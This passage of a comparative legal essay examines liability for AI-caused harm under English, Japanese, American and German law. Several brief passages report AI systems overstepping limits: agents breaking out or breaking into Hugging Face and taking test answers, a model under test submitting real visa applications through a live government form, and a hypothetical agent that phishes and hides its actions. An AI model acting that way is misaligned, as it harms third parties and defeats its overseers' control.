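Vicarious liability does not extend to an AI system's own failures, but a separate rule gives some claimants better protection. Some organisations owe a non-delegable duty, which they cannot hand over to a contractor. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises the Supreme Court's 2013 description of this duty: if an organisation outsources an integral part of its functions and the contractor performs it negligently, the organisation is still liable to the person harmed. Such duties are rare, but hospitals, schools, prisons and care homes may owe them.

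In the taskforce's example, an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys a diagnostic AI tool from an outside developer, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. According to A&O Shearman, the Trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep the patient safe. It could then seek a share of the damages from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. This helps the patient, who can sue the Trust and leave it to pursue a developer that may be abroad.

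The protection may have a limit. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin state the rule, the organisation is liable for its contractor's negligence. If neither the hospital nor the developer was negligent and the tool failed anyway, the patient might have no claim.

### Negligent use and negligent refusal

Professionals must show the skill and care of reasonably competent members of their profession, and the taskforce applies this standard to AI as it would to any other tool. A lawyer could be negligent for failing to investigate an AI system before using it on client work, or for putting confidential information into an insecure one. Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a lawyer who uses AI to assess a client's chances without telling the client is probably in breach too. Telling the client does not excuse careless use.

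The taskforce accepts that it is easier to demand checks on an unpredictable system than to carry them out. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, it expects courts either to limit how much checking they expect or to conclude that the professional should not have used AI at all, depending on the context.

The taskforce also thinks that a professional may be negligent for *not* using AI. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists its examples: a radiologist who does not use a system that is highly effective at identifying tumours and available at reasonable cost, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a very large volume of similar transactions, and a solicitor who does not suggest that a client consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing a mass of documents.

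The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers called the radiologist example "overly simplistic" when it appeared in the draft. In its view, failing to use cutting-edge technology is unlikely to be negligent, because a tool becomes part of the required standard only after large studies, clinical guidelines and recommendations from bodies such as the medical royal colleges. The taskforce assumes a tool of known effectiveness and the association describes how doctors would come to know that a tool is effective, so their disagreement is really about how soon an actual tool would qualify. The association is probably right that this takes longer than the example suggests.

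The duty in the solicitor example is lighter, since the solicitor only has to raise the option. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin add that some clients may prefer to give up a possible benefit of AI to avoid a possible risk, so the professional's job is to explain the choice.

### Narrow tools, general models and the firms in between

The developer of a narrow application knows what its customers will do with it. A firm that sells software for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its output was likely to contain harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. Customers can put a foundation model to an enormous range of uses, so a claimant may struggle to show that the harmful use was foreseeable. The taskforce therefore thinks the developer of a foundation model is unlikely, in most circumstances, to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently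 tested uses.

Suppose the scan-reading firm built its product on another company's foundation model, and a flaw in that model makes the product miss certain tumours. The hospital compensates a patient and claims the money back from the firm. When the firm seeks to recover the money from the model's developer, the developer replies that it never foresaw medical use, or that the firm should have tested for the flaw. The developer's contract may also exclude liability for what its customers build. The firm then bears the loss, unless it negotiated better terms or bought insurance. Clyde & Co point out that one defect in a widely used model could affect thousands of users at once, so many such firms could face claims from the same cause.

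This division is reasonable where the application firm can test for the harm, but less convincing where only the model's developer can find or repair the fault. It will also weaken as general chatbots become a common source of medical or legal advice, because a developer can hardly call a widespread use unforeseeable. Mandagere connects this point with *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian case in which the claimants argue that ChatGPT encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI replies that the chatbot told the user more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. Because OpenAI both built the model and supplied the chatbot, it could not easily blame another firm for failing to test its application.

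The taskforce takes a firmer position on harm that AI systems cause by acting autonomously. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it thinks a developer or business user is "highly likely" to be liable for such harm "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". It expects liability for deliberate misuse by criminals only in rare cases, such as when the AI was obviously dangerous.

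The taskforce defines AI by its unpredictability but makes liability depend on what people could foresee. The two are largely compatible because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. The scan-reading firm cannot predict which tumour its product will miss, but it can predict that it will miss some. An agent that finds an unexpected way to reach its goal is a harder case, and a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer could not have predicted the manner of failure. A&O Shearman report that the taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable unless the courts develop tort law further.

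### Proving what caused the harm

Suppose a patient's cancer spreads after the tool misses a tumour, and the patient says that the developer tested it on too few scans. The patient must prove that better testing would have made a difference. The taskforce expects the usual "but for" test to work in many such cases, and it suggests that experts could produce evidence by running the system with different inputs or safeguards and comparing the results. They would need access to the version that the hospital used, which the developer may since have replaced. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore advises lawyers to think early about preserving audit logs and testing records.

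If the developer carelessly failed to keep the records, a court can treat the patient's evidence generously and the developer's critically. The Court of Appeal took this approach in 2010 in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet*, a case against a shipping company. The authors think it could apply to a developer that should have recorded a system's inputs and did not.

When several wrongdoers contribute to one harm, the doctrine of material contribution to damage may allow a claimant to succeed by showing that a defendant's breach contributed materially, even if it was not a "but for" cause. The taskforce's example is two waste plants, one with human staff and one that uses an AI system, which carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise the example, the claimant hardly needs the doctrine, because the river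 would have stayed below the threshold if either plant had not discharged. The doctrine matters more with three plants, any two of which would discharge enough to cross the threshold. Each could then argue that the harm would have happened without it, and under the "but for" test the claimant would lose against all three. Courts have mostly used the doctrine in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, but the Supreme Court recently endorsed it more generally.

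The last resort is the exception that the House of Lords, then the highest court, made in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several exposures, and scientists could not tell which exposure was responsible. The court held that it was enough for a defendant's breach to have materially increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that a court might relax the test for causation in a similar way because AI is opaque. This is its least secure suggestion, because courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury. Everyone in *Fairchild* also knew that asbestos had caused the disease, whereas the patient with the missed tumour may be unable to show that poor testing contributed to the error at all.

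### What changed after consultation

The main conclusions survived the consultation, but the authors filled several gaps, which Mishcon de Reya set out.

| Subject | January draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Harm through a supplier's AI | Vicarious liability only | Adds non-delegable duties |
| Several causes of one harm | Did not discuss material contribution | Sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply it |
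| Claimant's own carelessness | Did not discuss it | Allows a partial defence |
| Defamation by AI | Distinguished creators of a statement from those who merely spread it | Asks who "participated in, or authorised" publication |

The partial defence is contributory negligence, which lets a court reduce damages but not to zero. The panel imagines a driver whose AI route planner suggests crossing soft, tidal sands. The driver knows the danger but crosses anyway and gets stuck, and so would recover only part of the cost of retrieving the vehicle. The panel thinks courts will reduce damages more readily for commercial users than for private individuals.

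According to Enyo Law, the defamation passage means that a business that reviews AI-generated text before publishing it will be liable as an editor. A business that uses AI to publish text without reviewing it is probably liable too, and Whittaker notes that several common defences will then be unavailable. Some statutory defences fit AI-generated text badly in any case. For example, one that protects website operators assumes there is a human "poster" with whom the operator can correspond.

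### Objections and replies

The Law Society called for easier proof in March 2026, while the panel was still revising its draft, the Law Gazette reported. The final text has a longer treatment of causation, which meets part of that request. But the panel predicts only that courts *might* relax the test, and it can hardly promise more because it has no power to change the law. After publication, the society's vice president, Brett Dixon, welcomed the clarity for professionals but still saw uncertainty about product liability and about harm without evidence of negligence, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain*.

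The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers said that a law firm takes a very large risk with each case if it cannot tell how a court will treat causation, so injured people may struggle to find a lawyer. If so, the courts will be slow to settle the question. The association also feared that a court could treat an AI system's newly learned behaviour as an independent event that breaks the chain between the developer's carelessness and the harm, which would leave nobody liable.

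The taskforce has a better reply to the second fear. It thinks courts would be slow to reach that result because policy favours finding a responsible person. It also compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose acts courts do not usually treat as breaking the chain of causation, even when they are deliberate.

On product liability, the association thought the draft was misleading. The authors wrote that they "would not expect an AI system to cause complications", and gave the example of a smart fridge that burns down a house. The owner has to show that the fridge was defective, but not which part failed. This is legally correct, but the association asked how an owner without access to the software could show that an update had made the fridge dangerous. It also asked whether the final time limit for such claims would run from the sale or the update. Japan's study group split over a similar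 question about the warehouse robot.

The taskforce thinks an application developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has released updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman objects that this creates an "obvious risk of perverse incentives", since a firm that leaves its product alone might avoid the duty, but notes some authority for the taskforce's view. In *Tulip Trading* (2023) the Court of Appeal thought it at least arguable that developers of cryptocurrency software owed duties to owners who said their coins had been stolen, because the developers controlled the software by updating it.

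A&O Shearman replies that withholding updates is even riskier, because it makes accidents more likely and a court that finds a duty on other grounds may treat the missing update as a breach. This should persuade the scan-reading firm, which probably owes patients a duty anyway. It is less reassuring for a small firm that may not owe a duty, because sending out a fix might create one.

### A forecast and a classification

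METI's classes of AI use and its list of factors help a firm work out what care to take. The taskforce considers who in the supply chain a court would hold responsible, and usually concludes that this depends on the facts. Japanese firms therefore have a procedure they can follow before buying a system, though no court may ever adopt it. The taskforce's forecast gives English firms less of a procedure, but it rests on doctrines that English courts already use.

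The English text distinguishes foundation-model developers from application developers, whereas METI's cases leave out the situation where the developer and provider are separate firms. But METI explains in more detail than the English text does when a business may stop checking each output.

The two also differ on AI systems that outperform people. In Japan, a firm that substitutes such a system for human judgment and manages it properly has no duty to catch every error. In England, a professional who ignores such a system may be negligent, and one who adopts it must still oversee its work.

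## The United States: the case for leaving it to the courts

The English panel could forecast the law on AI because judges had spent generations developing the law in other areas. People who want courts to go first conclude that judges should now develop the law on AI in the same way, since the quality of a forecast depends on the judgments behind it. The United States comes closest to following this advice. Its courts share England's common-law tradition, but its federal government has published nothing like METI's handbook, and each state develops its own tort law.

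### What a court has that a panel lacks

METI's warehouse robot example is hypothetical. METI chose the robot's weight and speed, what the worker did and which safeguards failed, and its conclusions depend on those choices. A court has to work with the facts of a real accident, which may involve both a plainly careless driver and a manufacturer that had oversold its software. The judge cannot simplify those facts to make the principle clearer.

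A lawsuit also has two sides, each with a lawyer paid to find the weak points in the other's case. Nobody represents the parties in METI's hypothetical cases. The study group heard from observers and took public comments, but no one in the room stood to lose money if the inspection firm with the stray cutter blade escaped liability.

The strongest argument for courts is probably compulsory disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery. A judge can order a company to hand over test results, logs and internal emails, while an expert panel can only ask for them. Lawyers can also question the company's engineers under oath. This matters for AI because companies know things that outsiders do not. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) notes that AI firms often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases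 only after independent researchers had found them.

Claimants may not always need to show how an AI system works internally to prove fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. That inference is straightforward because everybody knows what a red light requires. It would be harder to infer fault from a missed tumour, because even a carefully designed system makes some mistakes.

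METI asks whether an AI system is accurate and safe enough to replace a person, but it sets no threshold. Deciding what counts as enough is partly a matter of values. Juries bring ordinary people's judgment to that decision, and they have at least as good a claim to make it as a ministry does.

Finally, courts can correct their mistakes, which tend to be small. Parties can appeal a ruling but not a handbook. A bad decision about lane-keeping software does limited damage because it does not bind a later court in a case about chatbots. But if METI has put the line between assistive and substitutive AI in the wrong place, every firm that follows the guidance will repeat the error.

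The drawback of this caution is that a court cannot rule until someone has been harmed, and it takes many disputes to cover what one guidance document can. Supporters answer that Washington often offers no alternative. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, told Axios that there is "complete political gridlock" and that firms like Clarkson's can act almost as private attorneys general, using existing consumer and product law to do a public enforcer's work.

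### Washington's preference for lawsuits

In autumn 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", both said that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

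Bessent also resisted what he described as a request from the AI companies for protection from liability. Some of their own researchers had publicly warned of a chance of human extinction, and Bessent said on television on 21 September that the labs could not issue such warnings and also ask the government for a "liability shield". Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said the labs could slow down whenever they wanted to.

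A Treasury secretary cannot make anyone liable, because state judges and legislatures control most tort law and the federal government is mainly limited to enforcing federal statutes. President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of control, but the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts by itself. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may also be too weak. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it is unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

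Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department form. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was meant to fill out a practice copy, which had failed to load. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force that Trump had created in late September, responded with a warning that "companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. The task force called this a national security obligation, but its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

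Within about a week, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, the federal standards institute and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. These may work in law much as Japan's AI Guidelines for Business do. They bind nobody, but a claimant's lawyer can show them to a jury as evidence of what a careful developer does. The United States leaves liability to its courts, but it has begun to give them official advice.

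The task force met again on 12 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. JRJ's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese financial site's repost of a news report, cites an anonymous official who said the task force urged agencies to cap regulatory liability for 12 months or longer so that AI firms would report serious incidents. The reason given was that the old thresholds for punishing cybersecurity failures might be out of date and discourage firms from sharing information. The report calls this a reversal of October's threats. The official statement, as The Express Tribune summarises it, was narrower. It mentioned "options" to encourage providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. It mentioned AI developers only in connection with national reporting standards.

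Both accounts could be true, because officials often go further in a meeting than in a press statement. But the claim that the task force wanted to protect AI developers comes from only one unnamed person, and a request to agencies is not yet a policy.

Even if the report is accurate, it concerns only penalties from agencies. An agency's promise not to fine a company does not cancel an injured person's right to sue it. Bessent's position on tort therefore still stands, though awkwardly. A company that reports an incident creates a document that a claimant may later obtain through disclosure, so its lawyers may still advise it to say as little as possible. Removing that fear would also mean limiting private lawsuits, a protection Bessent refused to give companies.

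### How a lawsuit becomes law

An American tort case has four main stages, and most cases end before the last.

1. The claimant files a complaint, and the company usually responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow any compensation. New legal questions, such as whether a chatbot is a product, often get their first answer here.
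2. If the case survives, the disclosure stage begins. Afterwards the company may ask for summary judgment, on the ground that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.
3. At trial the jury decides what happened and whether the company met the legal standard. It gives a result and sometimes percentages of fault, but not an essay on the law. The loser can ask the trial judge to set the verdict aside.
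4. The loser can appeal. Appeal judges do not hear the witnesses again. They examine whether the trial judge applied the right law and whether the damages exceed what the law permits, and their published decision binds lower courts in their territory.

Only the fourth stage reliably makes law, though a trial judge's written ruling can persuade other judges.

Claims under state tort law can also reach federal court, often because the parties come from different states. The federal judge must then apply the state's law and, if the state's highest court has not ruled on the question, predict how it would rule. A federal judge in Florida facing a new question about AI is therefore in much the same position as the English taskforce, except that the judge's prediction decides who pays.

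A settlement stops the process at whatever stage it has reached. The company pays, the claimant drops the case, and typically neither admits anything. The terms often stay private. Other judges can still read earlier rulings in the case, but a company generally cannot appeal a refusal to dismiss until the case is over, so if it settles, no higher court reviews that ruling. Both sides may be better off, but people with similar cases later on lose the benefit of an answer.

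Five sets of cases show how far American courts have got.

| Case | Filed | Who sued | What they allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | 2021 | A dead woman's family and an injured man | Tesla's Autopilot was defective, and Tesla failed to warn about its limits |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | February 2023 | A job applicant | Screening software discriminated by race, age and disability |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | The mother of a 14-year-old | A chatbot drew the boy into a harmful relationship before he took his own life |
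| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | The parents of a 16-year-old | ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts |
| State suits against OpenAI | June and October 2026 | Nine state attorneys general | OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not |

### Benavides v. Tesla: a verdict under appeal

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed. He dropped a phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

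McGee settled separately with the victims, so the trial was about Tesla. According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, Tesla maintained that it had never intended Autopilot to replace a driver's judgment and attention, although its own descriptions of it made bold claims. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the family's loss and Angulo's injuries at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. According to Carscoops, this was the first time a federal jury had ruled on a fatal Autopilot crash, because Tesla usually wins such cases or settles them before a verdict. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

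Tesla's defence is close to the reasoning that METI borrowed from the Fukushima navigation judgment. The supplier offered an aid and told the driver to keep watching, and the driver did not. On METI's reading, the supplier would then normally have little to pay. The Florida jury accepted most of this argument and blamed McGee for two-thirds of the accident, but it still held Tesla partly responsible. The victims were also bystanders who had never seen a warning from Tesla, which is the difference that worried one participant in METI's study group.

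Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set aside the verdict. In a 71-page motion, its lawyers said that it conflicted with Florida tort law, constitutional due process and "common sense". Bloom refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised nothing new.

The case is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber, a business lobby that has filed a brief for Tesla, and its allies object to a rule that would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. NetChoice, a technology trade association that joined the brief, says the jury judged a 2019 car by today's industry standards. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award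 Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve the $200 million in punitive damages.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the three states' attorneys general also want the court to overturn the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. The request for a limit makes sense only if "compensatory damages" means Tesla's own share of $43 million, which would reduce the punitive award to about $129 million. Three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million, and the punitive award is already below that.

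So far *Benavides* has settled only one dispute, and the case is on appeal. The appeal could settle how to calculate punitive damages when a driver and a carmaker share the blame, and perhaps whether a jury may fault a company for lacking safeguards that its competitors also lacked. But the Eleventh Circuit would be interpreting Florida law, and the Florida Supreme Court could later disagree.

Tesla has changed its software many times in the seven years since the crash, so a ruling on the 2019 version will guide later cases only in general terms.

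### Chatbots: one settlement and a queue of claims

*Garcia* produced the most interesting early ruling before the case stopped. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. The company and its co-defendant, Google, asked the court to dismiss the mother's claims. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of them go ahead and provisionally answered two new questions. The defendants had argued that the constitutional protection of free speech covers a chatbot's output, but Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She also treated the app as a product under product liability law where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in conversations.

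This is more generous to claimants than the Hangzhou court's ruling that a generative AI service is not a product, or Japan's Product Liability Act, which covers only movable goods. But in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle the case, along with several brought by other families. Conway's two answers therefore remain one trial judge's view, reached before anyone had tested the evidence, and other judges can adopt or ignore them.

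*Raine* raises similar questions but is more likely to produce binding law, because the family sued in California's own courts. An appeals court there would rule on California law directly, whereas a federal judge would have to predict it. The family's claims include product liability and negligence. OpenAI blames misuse of the product and points to the chatbot's repeated advice to seek help. The complaint and the defence leave open whether a chatbot's design can be defective in the way a machine's can, and whether a user's breach of the terms of use protects the company.

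In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, families will have to prove that the company was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring the model, but nobody yet agrees on what careful practice looks like. Axios counts a dozen lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, so the question should eventually reach an appeal court unless OpenAI settles them all.

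Companies may find it harder to settle quietly with state attorneys general. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported that month. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states. An attorney general sues for the public and does not need to find an injured person willing to spend years in court. If a state does settle, the terms are usually public, but they bind only the company that signs and leave the legal question open for its competitors. These cases and California's separate suit of November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack are too recent to have resolved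 anything.

### Mobley v. Workday: a ruling about software that decides

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used it and got none. He sued Workday instead of the employers. His claim is for discrimination under federal statutes, not tort, but it raises the same difficulty of suing a supplier for a decision that its customer formally made.

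Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to try again. In July she let the revised claim proceed on a new basis. Anti-discrimination law covers an employer's "agents", meaning people or firms to whom the employer has handed part of its work. Lin reasoned that Workday could be one because employers had allegedly left its software to reject some applicants and recommend others. A spreadsheet that only sorts names as the employer directs would be different. This distinction is close to the one METI draws between assistive and substitutive AI, but Lin reached it by applying an old statute to the facts alleged in one complaint.

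In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age-discrimination claim. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The decision did not settle whether the software discriminates.

Of the American cases here, *Mobley* has done the most to answer the general legal question of whether a software supplier can be liable as the employer's agent. But the answer comes from a single trial judge, who assumed the facts that Mobley has to prove.

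### A German court goes first

Courts can also rule first in civil-law countries. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected two defences: that users can check the information themselves, and that they know not to trust AI output blindly. The court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

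The English taskforce expected a business that publishes unreviewed AI text to be liable for defamation, and the German court's reasoning, which treats the summaries as Google's own words, fits that prediction well. The taskforce also thought that a company merely passing on labelled AI output probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy, but that passage concerns people who lose money by relying on a statement. The contrast with Japan is sharper, because METI suggested that clear notice of possible mistakes could be an important factor in a company's favour, while the German judges gave little weight to users' knowledge that mistakes were possible.

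The ruling does not bind other German courts, and an appeal court may disagree with it. It could still affect many cases, because Google produces every summary in the same way. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of summaries contained mistakes, and calculates that five trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That figure is too high, because not every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of it would mean a great many possible claims.

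American courts must first decide whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act applies. This 1996 federal law protects internet services from liability for content that other people provide. Schneier argues that it doesn't cover an AI summary because the AI rewrites its sources and chooses what to include, as an editor would. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified MacIsaac as a sex offender, so a common-law court may soon have to decide whether it agrees with the German court.

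### Are the norms too young for tort?

Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, thinks it is too early to rely on tort law. Negligence law depends on rough agreement about what a reasonable company would do. Weil (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Liability* that Frazier thinks norms for AI are still forming, that judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to apply liability consistently, and that differing state rules would burden small developers most. Frazier therefore supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on many state AI rules.

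*Benavides* offers some evidence for Frazier's view. The appeal depends partly on whether the jury applied the standards of 2019 or 2025, the kind of dispute that arises when norms change faster than courts decide cases. An AI company sued today over a model it released last year could face a worse version of the same problem.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts that the norms are unsettled but sees this as a reason to rely on liability. He argues that rules made in advance require people to agree on how dangerous AI is, and they do not. Liability works without that agreement because what companies pay depends on the harm that occurs, which will be small if the optimists are right and large if the pessimists are. This gives companies, which know more about their systems than any regulator, a reason to find the best precautions themselves. State laws differ,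 but Weil replies that the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state.

Weil concedes more to Frazier on negligence itself. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, asking whether the developer used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all while safety techniques were still immature.

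Weil proposes strict liability. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals identities through phishing emails and hides what it is doing, so the user could neither foresee nor detect it. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer neglected, and there may be none. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make the developer liable for an AI's conduct if the same conduct by a human would be a tort and neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it.

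This is a good answer to Frazier, but it weakens the case for leaving the matter to judges. If Calo is right that courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability on their own, the strict liability that Weil defends has to come from a legislature. Weil supports using tort law but doubts that judges applying existing law will use it enough. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 Weil warned that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law could leave nobody to pay.

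### Ball's alternative: contracts instead of lawsuits

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who has also worked on it at the White House, has the opposite worry, that courts will go too far. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball argues that American software has prospered behind an unwritten "liability wall". Most tort law deals with physical harm, nobody has settled the standard of care for programmers, and users accept contracts that exclude almost all liability. No statute protects the wall, however, and judges, juries and scholars built strict product liability in the twentieth century largely without legislative votes. Ball thinks they could extend it to AI in the same way, and cited the suit against Character.AI as an early sign of this before Judge Conway ruled on it.

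Ball also objects that tort compensates victims like a casino, with a few lucky claimants winning huge sums. *Benavides* gives this objection some support, since the settlement offer was $60 million, the verdict was $243 million, and the appeal may reduce the award to nothing.

Bessent and Ball both distrust heavy regulation, but they differ widely on lawsuits. Bessent thinks liability makes new rules unnecessary. Ball would consider accepting a regulator, or a set of industry standards, if companies that complied gained protection from lawsuits. Ball would prefer to go further and have AI systems acting for each side negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent, with better terms for a florist than for a hospital. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and participating AI companies would be shielded from tort claims. Ball does not expect this scheme to cover catastrophic risks.

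The scheme suits a company that buys an AI agent and wants to know who pays if it fails, but it works less well for third parties. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for them, but they would not take part in the negotiation, and the shield would take away the claim they have now. One of Weil's arguments in answer to Frazier also applies here. Bystanders, unlike customers, cannot influence a company by switching to a competitor, so they depend on the law to give it a reason to be careful. Naibel Benavides Leon had no contract with Tesla, and neither Tesla nor McGee would have had any commercial reason to negotiate good terms on her behalf.

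## The case that legislatures must settle it first

Weil's strict liability and Ball's shield against lawsuits would change the law in opposite directions, but both would almost certainly need a statute. The third camp starts from this need for legislation. Ministries interpret rules and judges apply them, so if the rules give a victim no claim, a clear interpretation only confirms that the victim has none. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in the law on AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

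### Software that is not a product

Legislators wrote Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 and Britain's Consumer Protection Act of 1987 for physical goods, and courts cannot plausibly read "movable goods" to include a chatbot on a website.

The English taskforce faced the same problem. The 1987 Act covers electricity, which is also intangible, but according to Clyde & Co, the taskforce thought that an AI system does not count as electricity merely because electrical processes carry its output.

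The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, plans to review product liability, including how the law should treat software and AI. After the commission consults and reports, Parliament would still have to find time for a bill to change the 1987 Act.

This gap is a weaker argument for legislation in the United States, where judges created much of product liability law. Judge Conway could treat the Character.AI app as a product without a legislature first amending the definition.

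### Harm that care would not have prevented

Negligence law leaves a second gap, which may grow as agents take on more work. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is still an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties (*Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*).

Suppose a developer supplies an agent to 10,000 businesses. Each year one agent in a thousand defrauds somebody of $50,000, even though the developer takes every precaution a court would demand. The victims lose $500,000 a year, and under negligence law the developer owes them nothing. Under strict liability it would owe them the full $500,000, giving it a reason to look for better precautions or stop supplying the riskiest customers. Courts deciding negligence cases would seldom ask whether the developer should have supplied fewer agents.

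The law already holds people liable for harm from some activities even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger and a firm that blasts with dynamite. Both must pay for the injuries they cause because their activities are uncommon and create large risks that care does not remove.

Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous* (2026), written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, argues that American courts already have "a ready-made framework" for advanced AI in strict liability for ultrahazardous activities. If that is right, no legislature needs to act. But courts have mostly applied the doctrine to physical dangers, and the agents took answers to a test. Judges would also have to decide whether the relevant activity is building frontier models, which few firms do, or using AI, which is now ordinary. The Future of Life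 Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, also compares AI with blasting in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), but it wants legislatures to set the rule. Its model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes a middle course in which a business would pay for accidents regardless of fault only where three conditions support it. These concern the nature of the risk that remains after precautions, who can reduce it and who can insure it. An AI financial adviser would not qualify, because a market crash hits all its clients at once and nobody can insure against that. Logue thinks common-law courts could apply these conditions case by case without legislation.

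The third camp overstates its case when it says that courts cannot close this gap. English and American judges made the rules of negligence and could relax them. Japanese judges have much less room, because Article 709 of the Civil Code requires intent or negligence. Common-law judges may still not relax the rules, and Calo's doubts about American courts seem well founded.

### What the EU changed

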